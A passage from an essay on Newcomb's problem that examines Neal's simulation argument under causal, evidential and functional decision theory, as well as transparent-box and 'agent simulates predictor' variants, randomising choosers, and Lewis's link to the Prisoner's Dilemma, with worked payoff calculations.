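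One reader joked that he would assume he was the copy and take one simulated box, so that the real him could take both real boxes. Aaronson answered that the real chooser does whatever the copy does. A causal decision theorist can answer more simply that the plan works only if the original knows he is the original. This answer doesn't depend on the two choosing alike.

Aaronson thought the idea was new, and repeated it in a 2013 book. But Neal had written a paper on it in the 1980s, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. He first published the idea in 2006, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. The paper uses Newcomb's problem to show how a thought experiment can mislead people who accept a fantastic assumption (near-perfect prediction) and then keep reasoning from a premise it undermines (that you are choosing after Omega has filled the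 box). David Lewis had come close to the idea in 1979. As Neal points out, Lewis suggested predicting his choice by putting an exact replica of him in the same situation, but didn't ask how he would know that he wasn't the replica.

Neal's 2006 paper also answers the argument that a friend who can see into the opaque box would hope that the agent takes both. If the agent is the copy, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, Neal says, he will advise taking one box. That is true only if the friend might be part of the simulation himself. A friend who knows he is real also knows that Omega has finished its simulation, so he will still hope that the agent takes both.

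### The calculation

Let w be the agent's credence, or degree of confidence, that she is the original. Assume that the original and the copy both want the original to end up with as much money as possible. In Neal's analysis there are four possible situations, and the table shows what the original receives in each:

| | She is the original, and the copy took one box | She is the original, and the copy took both | She is the copy, and the original will take one box | She is the copy, and the original will take both |
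|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | M | $0 | M | M + K |
| She takes both boxes | M + K | K | $0 | K |
| Gain from taking one | −K | −K | +M | +M |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better in the first two columns and worse in the last two. CDT weights the gains by her credence in being each person:

gain from one-boxing = (1 − w)M − wK

If she thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the copy, w is 1/2 and the gain is $499,500. The gain is positive as long as her credence in being the copy, 1 − w, is above K/(M + K), which is just under 0.1 percent.

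The accuracy R does not appear in this formula. One-boxing costs the original K whatever the copy chose, and if she is the copy, it gains M whatever the original goes on to do. So under CDT it doesn't matter how likely the two are to agree. Under EDT it does matter, because her choice is evidence about what the other one does. If R is the probability that they agree, and w is 1/2, then

gain from one-boxing under EDT = R(M − K)

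This comes to $899,100 when R is 0.9. When R is 0.5, it is $499,500, the same as under CDT, because her choice is then no evidence of the other's. When R is above 0.5, EDT gives a larger figure because it treats her taking one box as evidence that the other probably has too, whereas CDT counts only the effect of a single choice. But there are two choosers, and as Neal notes, twice $499,500 is $999,000, the full difference between both taking one box and both taking two.

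R drops out of the CDT formula only if Omega errs because the copy and the original choose differently. If they always choose alike but the careless assistant reverses the result 10 percent of the time, the copy's choice changes the chance of a full box by only 0.8. At w = 1/2, the gain under CDT then falls to $399,500, half of the $799,000 that FDT gives for the same assistant.

### Causal decision theory against both kinds of predictor

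Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. It recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on categories and one box when the predictor simulates people's thoughts. Neal also holds that only simulation could make a predictor almost perfect. If so, the strong appeal of one-boxing against an almost perfect Omega gives no support to EDT, because CDT also recommends one box there. The two theories disagree only about less accurate predictors, and he thinks our considered intuitions favour two-boxing in those cases.

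Nozick described people who take one box if the predictor is nearly certain to be right but both if it is right only 60 percent of the time. Neal's view could justify this, because it holds that the nearly certain predictor must be simulating them and the less accurate one is probably using statistics.

The possibility that the chooser is the simulation is less convincing as an explanation of why one-boxing appeals to people. Most of them have surely never wondered whether they were a simulation, and many would still want to take one box if assured that Omega's model was accurate but had no experiences. In that case, Neal would advise taking both. The dispute with EDT is therefore unchanged for any very accurate predictor that creates no second conscious person.

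### How many copies there might be

Neal sets w at 1/2 because there is one original and one copy, and nothing the agent knows favours either. He leaves aside an agent who only suspects that Omega simulates people. If she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it does, she could divide that 1 percent equally between being the original and being the copy, which makes her 0.5 percent confident that she is the copy. Or she could give extra weight to the possibility in which more people are in her position, which raises that confidence to 0.99 percent.

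The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, with no memory of the first waking if there is a second. People disagree about whether, on waking, she should put the chance that the coin landed "once" at 1/2 or 1/3. Neal argues for 1/3, which corresponds to the higher figure here. The chooser doesn't have to settle the matter with Newcomb's usual sums, because under CDT one-boxing gains about $4,000 if she is 0.5 percent confident of being the copy and about $8,900 if she is 0.99 percent confident.

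With several copies, counting heads can lead her badly wrong. Take counterfactual mugging, and change the sums so that Omega asks for $101 on heads and on tails pays $100 to someone it predicts would have paid. Suppose that on tails it runs two identical copies to make the prediction. An agent who hears the request might think that she has a two-thirds chance of being a copy. If she believes that each copy's payment brings in $100, paying seems to gain her

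(2/3) × $100 − (1/3) × $101 = $33

But someone who follows this policy loses an average of 50 cents a game, since she pays $101 on heads and receives $100 on tails. The calculation counted the same $100 twice, once for each copy.

CDT avoids the mistake if the agent asks how much difference her own choice makes. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem Omega runs n copies and then picks one of them at random to go by. She has a chance of n/(n + 1) of being a copy, but each copy has only a 1/n chance of being the one that counts. One-boxing therefore gains

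(M − K)/(n + 1)

The expected gain from taking one box is $499,500 with one simulated copy and $99,900 with nine. It is positive for any number of copies, so an agent who doesn't know how many there are should still take one box.

It may not even be clear what counts as a copy. Omega could duplicate an artificial agent exactly, and Neal asks whether two computers running the same program in identical surroundings produce two conscious beings or one. If they produce two, he wonders whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to check for hardware faults, would also produce two. If identical runs produce only one being, there is no fact about which run the agent is, and it's hard to see what w would measure.

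### Three simulations and a majority

If Omega can't measure a brain exactly, it may run several simulations that vary at random and go by the majority. Neal works out what happens with three. He assumes that the original and all three copies choose at random in the same way, each taking one box with probability p. The chance that at least two copies take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the original can expect to receive qM + (1 − p)K. The best value of p is about 0.99983, which gives an expected $1,000,000.08. That is eight cents more than she would get by always taking one box. About once in 6,000 games she takes the extra thousand as well, which is worth 17 cents a game on average, and the risk that two copies will take both boxes costs her about 8 cents.

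An agent who doesn't know which of the four she is can find the same p for herself. She has a 1/4 chance of being the original and a 3/4 chance of being a copy. If she is a copy, her choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So one-boxing gains her

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p)M − (1/4)K

At the best value of p, 0.99983, the chooser expects the same payoff from taking one box as from taking both. If p were any higher, the other copies would almost always agree on one box without her, and she would do better to take both. If p were slightly lower, her vote would matter more often, and she would do better to take one. She therefore has no reason to change p.

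Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the original and the copies are one person who must make one choice. It does refute the claim that they must all take the same number of boxes, but it is no objection to FDT, because an algorithm can return a probability instead of a definite choice. An FDT agent would calculate what the original receives for each value of p that all four might use, and would also choose 0.99983.

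The example is a bigger problem for CDT than the eight cents suggest. The gain from one-boxing is also zero when p is about 0.00017, and negative below that. An agent who expects the other copies to take both boxes thinks her own vote almost never matters, so CDT recommends that she take both too. If all four reason this way, each follows CDT's recommendation given the others' choices, and the original leaves with $1,000.

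To recommend the policy worth a million, CDT needs a further rule for choosing between two stable patterns of behaviour. Neal uses such a rule in another problem, choosing the stable pattern with the higher expected payoff. The rule is sensible, but his claim that CDT is enough is less impressive if CDT needs it. FDT needs no extra rule here, because its agent compares policies for all four choosers at once.

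### Consciousness and concern for the original

Neal assumes functionalism in both papers. This is the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right part in producing thoughts and behaviour, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, a simulation that reproduces all the relevant workings of a person's brain also has that person's experiences. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation would be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. She knows she has experiences, so she knows she isn't the simulation. Neal thinks she should then treat Omega like a category predictor and take both boxes.

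But the zombie would also announce that it was obviously conscious, conclude that it was the original, and choose both boxes, so Omega would leave the opaque box empty. A causal decision theorist can accept this, since she thinks the original still chose correctly. It is strange, though, for the right choice to depend on whether anything in Omega's computer has experiences, when the payoffs would be the same either way.

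The chooser doesn't have to be sure of functionalism to take one box. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the simulation is conscious and that, if it is, she is equally likely to be the original or the copy. Her credence in being the copy is then 0.5 percent, which makes the expected payoff of one-boxing about $4,000 higher. Under CDT, taking both boxes would be better only if she were more than 99.8 percent sure that the simulation has no experiences.

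The argument also works only if the copy cares what happens to the original. The copy will never spend the money, and Omega will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses, so a copy that cared only about itself would be indifferent between taking one box and taking both. If an agent who might be either cares only about herself, her choice matters to her only if she is the original. She should therefore decide as if she were the original, and CDT would again tell her to take both boxes.

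Neal finds it bizarre for a simulation to be indifferent to the original when her thoughts are almost the same as the original's and she has never been sure that she isn't the original. He also doubts that this indifference is coherent. He says that who I am changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about this particular "me" would have no reason to care about her own future self.

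That goes too far. A person's future self will develop from her present self and remember what she is doing now, but the original will never remember the copy's thoughts. Someone could reasonably care about the first relation and not the second. What helps Neal more is how little concern the argument needs. Suppose she values a dollar for the original, if she is the copy, at a fraction c of what a dollar is worth to her if she is the original. Then one-boxing gains

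(1 − w)cM − wK

When w is 1/2, this is positive if c is above 0.001, that is, if the copy cares more than a thousandth as much about the original's money as the original does. The 2006 paper also offers a version that avoids questions of identity. If the agent had always meant to give the money to a good charity, she has the same reason to want the box full whether she is the original or the copy.

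### What Omega tells the copy

Omega tells each player that it has already made its prediction. This is false when the player is the copy, because the copy's choice will be the prediction. An Omega that creates conscious simulations is therefore less truthful than the character in the standard story.

The argument for one-boxing works only for an agent who thinks Omega may be telling her something untrue. If she trusted Omega completely, she would conclude from its words that she was the original, and under CDT she would then take both boxes. Her simulated copy would hear the same words, wrongly conclude that it was the original, and also take both boxes, so Omega would leave the opaque box empty.

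Omega could avoid the lie by saying, "Either I am simulating you now, or I have already made my prediction." The agent would then have good reason to be unsure whether she was the simulation, and the calculation would work. But she would no longer know that the boxes were already set, which is part of the usual description of the problem. Neal admits that his argument might break this condition. Anyone who insists on the condition, he says, should conclude that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. He would lose little if they did, because that conclusion would also remove the most persuasive case for one-boxing.

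A commenter on Aaronson's post also objected that the contents of simulated boxes aren't fixed, because whoever runs the simulation can wait for the choice and then change them. Aaronson answered that the copy still aims to maximise what the real chooser earns. Since the real boxes obey ordinary physical laws, the simulated boxes must obey them too as far as the copy is concerned. This answer addresses the physics of the boxes but doesn't make Omega's statement to the copy true.

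The lie does not affect the algorithmic argument for one-boxing. In the two-call program, both calls to S receive the same description of the problem, whether or not it is true at the time. If Omega predicts without creating anyone, it misleads nobody, because it only works out how the agent would respond to a statement that will be true by the time she hears it.

### Predicting without making a copy

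The weakest premise is that an accurate prediction requires a conscious copy. A commenter, Wolfgang, objected that Omega has to forecast only which boxes a person takes, so modelling a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that a person could base the choice on any memory or feeling she liked. Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, doubted that people can do this, since their powers of thought are limited. Aaronson then gave a more careful version, in which Omega has to reproduce only what might affect the choice, and the copy has to exist only at the moment of choosing. So whenever you have a thought relevant to the choice, you should be unsure whether it is yours or Omega's.

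This is more plausible, but it makes the argument depend on the person. Wolfgang suggested that if Aaronson's solution became famous, Omega could check whether each player knew and accepted it. Omega would nearly always predict that those who did would one-box, so they could safely take both boxes. That would make the predictions unreliable, but someone who accepted the argument years ago and never wavers may still be easy to predict from a few facts about her opinions, without a conscious simulation.

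Neal answers that anyone who wants us to take the paradox seriously should at least hint at how Omega could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. That is a reasonable demand for players who decide on the spot, because a stray thought could change their choice. It isn't hard to meet for players with settled views, since Omicron, who models only part of a person, might predict them almost perfectly.

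The difference between the two arguments is plainer when the predictor reads the agent's code. Suppose the agent is a program that spends a million steps on arithmetic, ignores the result, and returns "one". A programmer can predict its output by reading the last line, without going through the million steps. There is then no second run of the program that the agent might be, so its credence in being the original should be 1, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. But the programmer would have predicted "two" if the last line had returned "two", so the prediction depends on the program's output, s is 1, and FDT recommends taking one box.

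| How Omega predicts | CDT, if the agent may be a conscious copy and cares about the original | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a conscious simulation | One box | One box |
| Runs an accurate simulation without experiences | Both boxes | One box |
| Works out the output from the code without running it | Both boxes | One box |
| Uses categories unrelated to the agent's algorithm | Both boxes | Both boxes |

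The second and third rows apply only to an agent who knows which method Omega uses. An agent who doesn't know, and who thinks there is even a 1 percent chance of a conscious simulation, will take one box under either theory.

Each argument requires the agent to know something she has no general method for finding out. Under FDT, she has to know which predictions would change if her algorithm returned a different answer. Under CDT, she has to know which processes in the world might be having the thoughts she is having now.

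The two arguments also suit different people. A person who is still wavering may be predictable only by a simulation that follows her thoughts in detail, which gives her good reason to wonder whether she is the copy. A model like Omicron's may be enough to predict a person who settled on her rule long ago. Its prediction depends on her algorithm, but the model is probably much too simple to be a person.

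## Choosers that a simulation cannot predict

Even a perfectly detailed simulation can mispredict an agent who learns Omega's prediction before she chooses, because she can then do the opposite. She might learn it by looking into the box or by working it out.

### Transparent boxes

The easiest way to let her find out is to make both boxes transparent. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) cites an early version by Gibbard and Harper, in which the player opens the second box first, takes whatever is in it, and only then decides whether to take the thousand as well.

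If the player sees a million dollars, CDT and EDT agree that she should take both boxes, as they do whenever a player already knows what the boxes hold. An accurate Omega foresees this and leaves the box empty for followers of either theory, who go home with $1,000. Greene concludes that getting rich in the original game does not vindicate EDT, since followers of a theory that recommends leaving the thousand in both games could ask EDT's followers why they aren't rich in this one.

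Greene traces the disagreement to different views about what a thought experiment should vary. If we hold the prediction fixed and vary the act, taking both boxes earns K more, whether the boxes are open or closed. If we vary the decision theory that players use and let the predictor respond, a theory that recommends one box earns more in both games. This explains why the two sides find each other baffling, but it won't persuade Joyce's Rachel, who already grants that one-boxers do better.

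With closed boxes, the player needs only one answer. With open boxes she needs one for a full box and one for an empty box, so she has four possible policies:

| Policy | If she sees M | If she sees an empty box | Prediction that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | One box | One box | Only "one box" |
| Always two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | Only "two boxes" |
| Contrarian | Two boxes | One box | Neither |
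| Conformist | One box | Two boxes | Either |

When the boxes are transparent, Omega can't correctly predict a contrarian, who does the opposite of what it predicts. If it predicts that she will take one box, it puts in the million, and she sees the money and takes both boxes. If it predicts that she will take both, she sees an empty box, takes only that one, and leaves with nothing. Any prediction Omega makes about a conformist, who does what it predicts, will be correct. Neal thinks that transparent versions are "not entirely coherent" for this reason, and notes that the prediction in them has a causal effect on the choice, unlike in the standard problem.

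Simulating the player doesn't solve the problem, because Omega has to decide what the simulated player sees. Suppose it fills the box if she takes one box in the simulation. The payoffs are then:

| Policy | Simulated player sees M | Simulated player sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 |
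| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A commenter on cousin_it's list of Omegas recommended the contrarian policy for transparent boxes. This policy earns the highest possible payoff against one kind of simulation and the lowest against the other.

To be right, Omega has to work out the player's whole policy, meaning what she would do on seeing a full box and what she would do on seeing an empty one. It must then find a prediction that will still be true once she has seen the result. No such prediction exists for the contrarian, who does the opposite of whatever Omega predicted. Demski and Garrabrant say that such a scenario can't arise, and that either the predictor isn't accurate or it doesn't reveal its prediction.

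The conformist has a different problem, because two predictions would be accurate. Omega can control what she does by choosing between them, and an Omega that wanted to save money could always leave her box empty. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent can choose her pattern of responses to her own advantage. If she takes one box whatever she sees, the only accurate prediction is the one that pays her a million. She must be willing to leave with nothing if she sees an empty box, though an accurate Omega would never put her in that position.

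If Omega simulates a causal decision theorist looking at a full box, the copy sees a million dollars too, so seeing the money doesn't prove that she isn't the copy. If she thinks she might be, she has the same reason to take one box as she had when the boxes were closed.

### An agent with her own scanner

cousin_it's agent who copies Omega's scanner in order to defy its prediction is following the contrarian policy again, with the scanner as a way of seeing into a closed box.

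The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) presents the general conflict as one between the assumption that some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process and the assumption that some process acts contrary to any prediction it is given about itself. A process of the second kind can be written in a line or two of code, so the first assumption must be false.

Rice's theorem gives the version for computer programs. Take any property that concerns what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Taking one box is such a property. Suppose that someone claimed to have written a function, Predict, that always gets it right. An agent could then use this algorithm:

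```
if Predict(S) == "one":   return "two"
else:                     return "one"
```

Here S is the agent's own algorithm. Predict either returns a false answer about S or never returns an answer.

Yudkowsky replied in the 2009 discussion that the theorem rules out predicting all possible computations, but not predicting humans. He added that anyone who tries to work out what Omega will do "first" does so only to take both boxes. Omega can recognise that aim, however elaborate the calculation.

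He is right that the theorem doesn't limit what a predictor can do with the agents it actually meets. But a human with a copy of the scanner is one of those agents, so his point doesn't rule her out. The better answer is that her plan is hard to carry out. If Omega predicts by simulation, it has to simulate her using her scanner, which has to simulate her using her scanner, and so on, so neither Omega's calculation nor hers finishes. The commenter JGWeissman suggested limiting players to an hour and treating anyone who takes longer as a two-boxer. Omega then only has to simulate an hour of her thinking, and a player who spends the hour on an endless calculation gets an empty box.

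Another commenter, orthonormal, proposed an Omega that doesn't offer the game to anyone whose choice would contradict every prediction. cousin_it objected that Omega is supposed to care only about what people choose, but this Omega forbids certain thoughts. JGWeissman answered that an agent could never have won anything by following a line of thought that ends in a paradox, so it loses nothing by giving it up. That seems right, but the proposal changes what Omega's record means. A hundred correct predictions out of a hundred would show how well Omega predicts people it has already found predictable. Anyone offered the game could at least infer that she is one of them.

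One participant's more modest plan was to train a program on half of Omega's past games and test it on the other half. If the program was accurate and forecast that Omega would expect him to take one box, he would take both. Someone else objected that this was too much work for an extra thousand dollars.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

The regress disappears if the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and the predictor doesn't try to simulate her. The resulting problem is usually called "agent simulates predictor". *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by orthonormal, credits it to Gary Drescher.

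1. The predictor knows the agent's algorithm but can't run it to the end. It can only look for a short argument about what the algorithm will return.
2. The agent can run the predictor to the end, so she works out exactly what it believes.
3. That belief is now a fixed fact in her calculation, like the stored copy S1 in the altered version of the two-call program. Whatever it is, taking both boxes pays K more.
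4. She therefore takes both boxes.
5. The predictor can follow steps 2 to 4 without running anything. It predicts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent ends up with $1,000. If she had lacked the computing power to simulate the predictor, she might have reasoned that its prediction depended on her output, taken one box and received $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more.

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, made a formal model of the problem, and orthonormal's post compares this model with a similar one in which the agent succeeds. Both models use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever PA proves is true. One player has more computing power and can search PA proofs of any length, while the other has stronger axioms but can search only ZFC proofs up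 to a certain length.

Omega fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent first looks for a proof that one of her acts leads to $1,001,000. If she finds none, she tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and she takes the first act for which she finds a proof.

In the successful model, Omega uses PA and the agent uses ZFC:

1. The agent's search always ends, so PA can prove what she does by tracing each step.
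2. Her own axioms tell her that PA proves only truths. She therefore has a short proof that she takes one box exactly when Omega can prove that she does.
3. It follows that if she takes one box, she gets $1,000,000. She finds no proof that any act leads to $1,001,000.
4. She takes one box, and Omega proves this and fills it.

In the other model, the agent and Omega swap axioms. Omega's search is now the short one, so the agent can trace it and prove what it predicts. If Omega predicted one box, she would prove that taking both leads to $1,001,000, and take both. If it predicted two, the best result she could prove would be $1,000 from taking both, so she would still take both. Omega has a short proof that she will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

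The two agents differ in more than computing power. The successful agent can prove that Omega's reasoning is sound. The other agent knows what Omega concluded, but she can't even prove from her axioms that Omega's are consistent, so she can't count on its conclusions being true. A commenter on the post noted that two-boxing was defensible for such an agent, but found it worrying that she proves that taking one box pays nothing and never proves that it pays a million. Her proof is much like the spurious one that leads Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill.

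### Attempts to repair the agent

One remedy is for the agent to choose her policy before she uses her extra computing power. She doesn't know the prediction then, and can see that a policy of taking one box would lead the predictor to fill that box. Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT this way, as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. They also explain that this approach is limited because the earlier self has to foresee every situation that might come up. A real agent thinks of new possibilities as she goes along. If she fixes her policy after very little thought, she remains easy to predict but loses whatever she would have learned by thinking longer.

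LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, an index of posts on the problem, includes a 2012 proposal by Vladimir Nesov called the diagonal method, which uses the contrarian policy to the agent's advantage. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts two boxes if it doesn't find a proof. The agent resolves to take both boxes if she discovers early in her reasoning that the predictor predicts one. If the predictor proves only truths, she can't discover this early on, because she would then take both boxes and make the prediction false. But she can still prove that the predictor will predict one box if she takes one. She acts on this proof by taking one box and stops reasoning, so her decision is simple enough for the weak predictor to follow.

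The rule must stay in force long enough for her to find the useful proof, so whoever designs the agent has to know roughly how long that proof is. The method also relies on the predictor treating its failure to find a proof as a reason to predict two boxes. Nesov proposed the method only as one possible way to patch the problem.

Another suggestion was to let the agent reason about the length of her own proofs. She might prove that acting on any proof above a certain length brings her only $1,000, and so look for a shorter one. But she also needs to ignore a long proof once she has found it, and the formal agent in Slepnev's model had no rule for that.

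In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, the LessWrong writer Chris Leong raises the possibility that the problem is unfair and the agent doesn't need repair. The usual defence of Newcomb's problem is that Omega doesn't care how the agent reasons. Leong doubts that this defence holds here, since the weak predictor can deal only with algorithms below a certain complexity.

One participant replied to Leong by imagining a long series of these games, with a predictor that learns from earlier rounds. If an agent kept taking one box, the predictor would learn to predict that, whatever her code looked like, so only her policy would matter. But repeated play gives the agent a reason to build a reputation, which the standard problem rules out. Another participant accepted that the problem was unfair, and compared it to games in which being too clever gives the other players a reason to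 get rid of you.

The agent in Slepnev's model can't complain that the box is empty, because she takes both boxes, as Omega predicted. An agent who takes one box for reasons too long for the predictor to follow is worse off, because she makes the choice that Omega says it rewards and still finds the box empty.

### Agents who choose at random

An agent who can't work out the prediction might try to make her choice unpredictable. If she tosses a fair coin, Omega can learn only that each choice has a probability of one half, even from a perfect model of her reasoning. Nozick's rule leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, which Neal considers an unmotivated restriction. He thinks ruling out a strategy that people commonly use in games is as odd as leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

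Players who randomise create a difficulty for the usual account of Omega's accuracy. Neal imagines that half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Omega can tell the two groups apart and predicts each group's more likely choice. Its predictions are correct for 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that Omega predicted she would take one box. She therefore knows that the opaque box is full, and evidential decision theory recommends that she take both.

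Neal also reports a milder rule from Aaronson. If Omega predicts that someone will take one box with probability p, it fills the box with probability p. Her expected payoff is then

pM + (1 − p)K

This is highest when p is 1, so a player who thinks the chance of a full box follows her own p will take one box. A causal decision theorist holds the chance of a full box fixed at some value q, so she expects qM + (1 − p)K, which is highest when p is 0. The rule therefore preserves the original disagreement, but it loses some accuracy. The prediction matches the choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only one half for someone who tosses a fair coin.

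Omega needs some rule for players who choose at random. If it filled the opaque box for anyone at least as likely to take one box as two, a player could toss a fair coin, be sure of a full box, and collect the extra thousand half the time.

| Omega's rule | Always one box (p = 1) | Fair coin (p = 1/2) | Always two boxes (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box empty for randomisers | $1,000,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
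| Fill it with probability p | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| Fill it if p is at least 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 | $1,000 |

Under the first two rules, randomising is a mistake for anyone whose p affects the contents of the box. (It can be worth a few cents when Omega goes by a majority of several unreliable simulations.)

cousin_it thought that an agent with a scanner could defeat Aaronson's kind of rule as well, by reading p and then taking one box with probability 1 − p. The only value that survives this is p = 1/2, where the two are equal. Omega could predict that value and be right about it. The agent would then expect $500,500, about half of what she would get by taking one box and leaving the scanner at home.

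A simulation can predict some choices that feel random to the chooser. In Neal's example, someone decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the answer until she does the sum, but a simulation that included her memory of the number would get the same result. Omega might also simulate an ordinary coin toss accurately if it modelled her surroundings in enough detail.

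A coin toss can also let the player and her simulated copy choose differently. JGWeissman imagined that Omega tosses a coin, shows the real player how it landed, and shows the simulated player the opposite. Neither knows which of them she is, but they have different information. Suppose the policy is to take one box on heads and both on tails. If the coin lands tails, the copy sees heads and takes one box, so the real player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If it lands heads, the copy sees tails and takes both, so the real player takes one empty box and gets nothing. With a fair coin, the policy yields $500,500 on average. It would be better than always taking one box only if the coin landed tails more than 99.9 percent of the time.

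### What physics allows

Any simulation must start from a description of the person, and physics may limit how good that description can be. In quantum mechanics, the most complete description of a physical system is its quantum state, and no process can copy an unknown quantum state without changing the original. Neal concluded in a 2006 paper that simulating a person accurately may be impossible in principle if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works.

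Nobody knows whether a simulation could reliably predict human choosers. Ordinary, slightly inaccurate measurements of a brain might be enough for Omega, but the brain may be sensitive to small errors. An error that doubled at each step of some process would be about a billion times larger after thirty steps. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) repeats Aaronson's earlier argument that a reliable predictor must hold another copy of the player. If so, whatever prevents Omega from copying a player also prevents it from predicting her reliably. The obstacle is most serious when the player is still wavering, since a tiny difference might tip her choice.

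These physical limits rule out much less than people sometimes suppose. The opening post of *Is Omega Impossible?*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested that assuming an infallible Omega might be like assuming that 2 + 2 = 5, from which anything follows. Others replied that the problem needs only a predictor slightly better than chance. One person claimed to have already done better than chance at guessing how people would choose in similar problems.

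Another participant pointed out that the source of Omega's mistakes still matters. An Omega that asked people what they would do, and believed them, might well beat chance, because some people are honest. The best response to that Omega is to promise to take one box and then take both. Someone else in the discussion proposed that a player who knows where Omega's model of her comes from should check whether the model would do whatever she decides to do. A working copy of her would pass this test, but a model based on her promise would fail because she can break it.

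Ordinary technology can make such a copy of a computer program. The hardware obeys quantum mechanics, but the program's state is a string of bits, and engineers design circuits so that small disturbances don't flip them. Omega can read every bit and make an exact duplicate without changing the original.

The duplicate will make the same choice only if it receives the same inputs, so the program has to run in a sealed environment. Otherwise a clock, a message from outside or a physical source of random numbers could give the two runs different information. In a sealed environment, the program can get its "random" numbers only from a formula, which will give the duplicate the same ones. Omega can then keep the original paused until the duplicate decides.

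## The other prisoner as a predictor

Omega can predict a player's choice by letting a duplicate of her choose first. Another person facing the same choice is a much rougher duplicate, but Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a duplicate this rough is good enough to create Newcomb's problem.

In the usual story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer both the same deal. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) gives typical terms. If neither confesses, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets nine. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does. But if both confess, each serves nine years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent.

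Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". In the one-shot version, the suspects play once, can't communicate and care only about their own sentences.

Lewis replaces the years with money. Each prisoner sees a thousand dollars in a transparent box and may take it or leave it. If she leaves it, the other prisoner gets a million dollars in an opaque box. One prisoner's winnings are then:

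| | The other prisoner leaves her thousand (cooperates) | The other prisoner takes her thousand (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves her thousand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes her thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

### From a prediction to a prisoner

Two problems can have the same payoffs and still differ in how the choice relates to the circumstances. Lewis therefore compares the full conditions. In both problems, the player can take or leave a thousand dollars, and nothing she does now affects whether she gets a million. In Newcomb's problem, she gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. In the dilemma, she gets it if and only if the other prisoner leaves hers. Lewis turns the one condition into the other in five steps:

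1. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice. (People say that a new theory "predicts" things they had already observed.) Filling the box early is only one way of making sure that the choice can't affect it.
2. Nobody has to believe the prediction, or even make one. A computer could examine the player and send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box. It is enough that the million depends on a process whose result would justify a prediction.
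3. Simulation is such a process. One makes a replica of the player, puts it in a replica of her situation, and sees whether it takes its thousand.
4. The replica can be a scale model, a pattern of bits or beads on an abacus, and it doesn't have to be accurate. Even a poor one may have some predictive power.
5. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

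The dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side. Each prisoner is the player in one and the predictor in the other.

Lewis claims that both problems must have the same answer, but his argument doesn't determine which answer is right. People who take one box because Omega is reliable have the same reason to cooperate with someone who thinks as they do. Lewis himself would take both boxes, and he thought a prisoner should defect however similar the two are, since taking the thousand has no effect on whether she gets her million. He also replied to people who refuse to trust intuitions about "goofball cases" like Newcomb's that Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life.

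### How often the two choices must match

With Lewis's payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating if the chance that the two prisoners choose alike is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for the boxes. Other payoffs give other thresholds. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, C for mutual cooperation, D for mutual defection and L for cooperating alone. Let m be the probability that the other prisoner does the same as you, and assume that it is equal for both of your choices. Then

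value of cooperating = mC + (1 − m)L

value of defecting = mD + (1 − m)T

Cooperating has the higher value when m(C − D) is greater than (1 − m)(T − L), which gives

m > (T − L) / ((T − L) + (C − D))

| Payoffs | T | C | D | L | Match probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's dollars | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5005 |
| Badici's years in prison | 0 | −1 | −9 | −10 | 0.556 |
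| Points common in game theory | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.714 |

The dollar version makes cooperation look easy because the temptation to defect is only a thousandth of the prize. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a prisoner who expects a 70 percent chance that the other's choice will match their own should defect, even under EDT.

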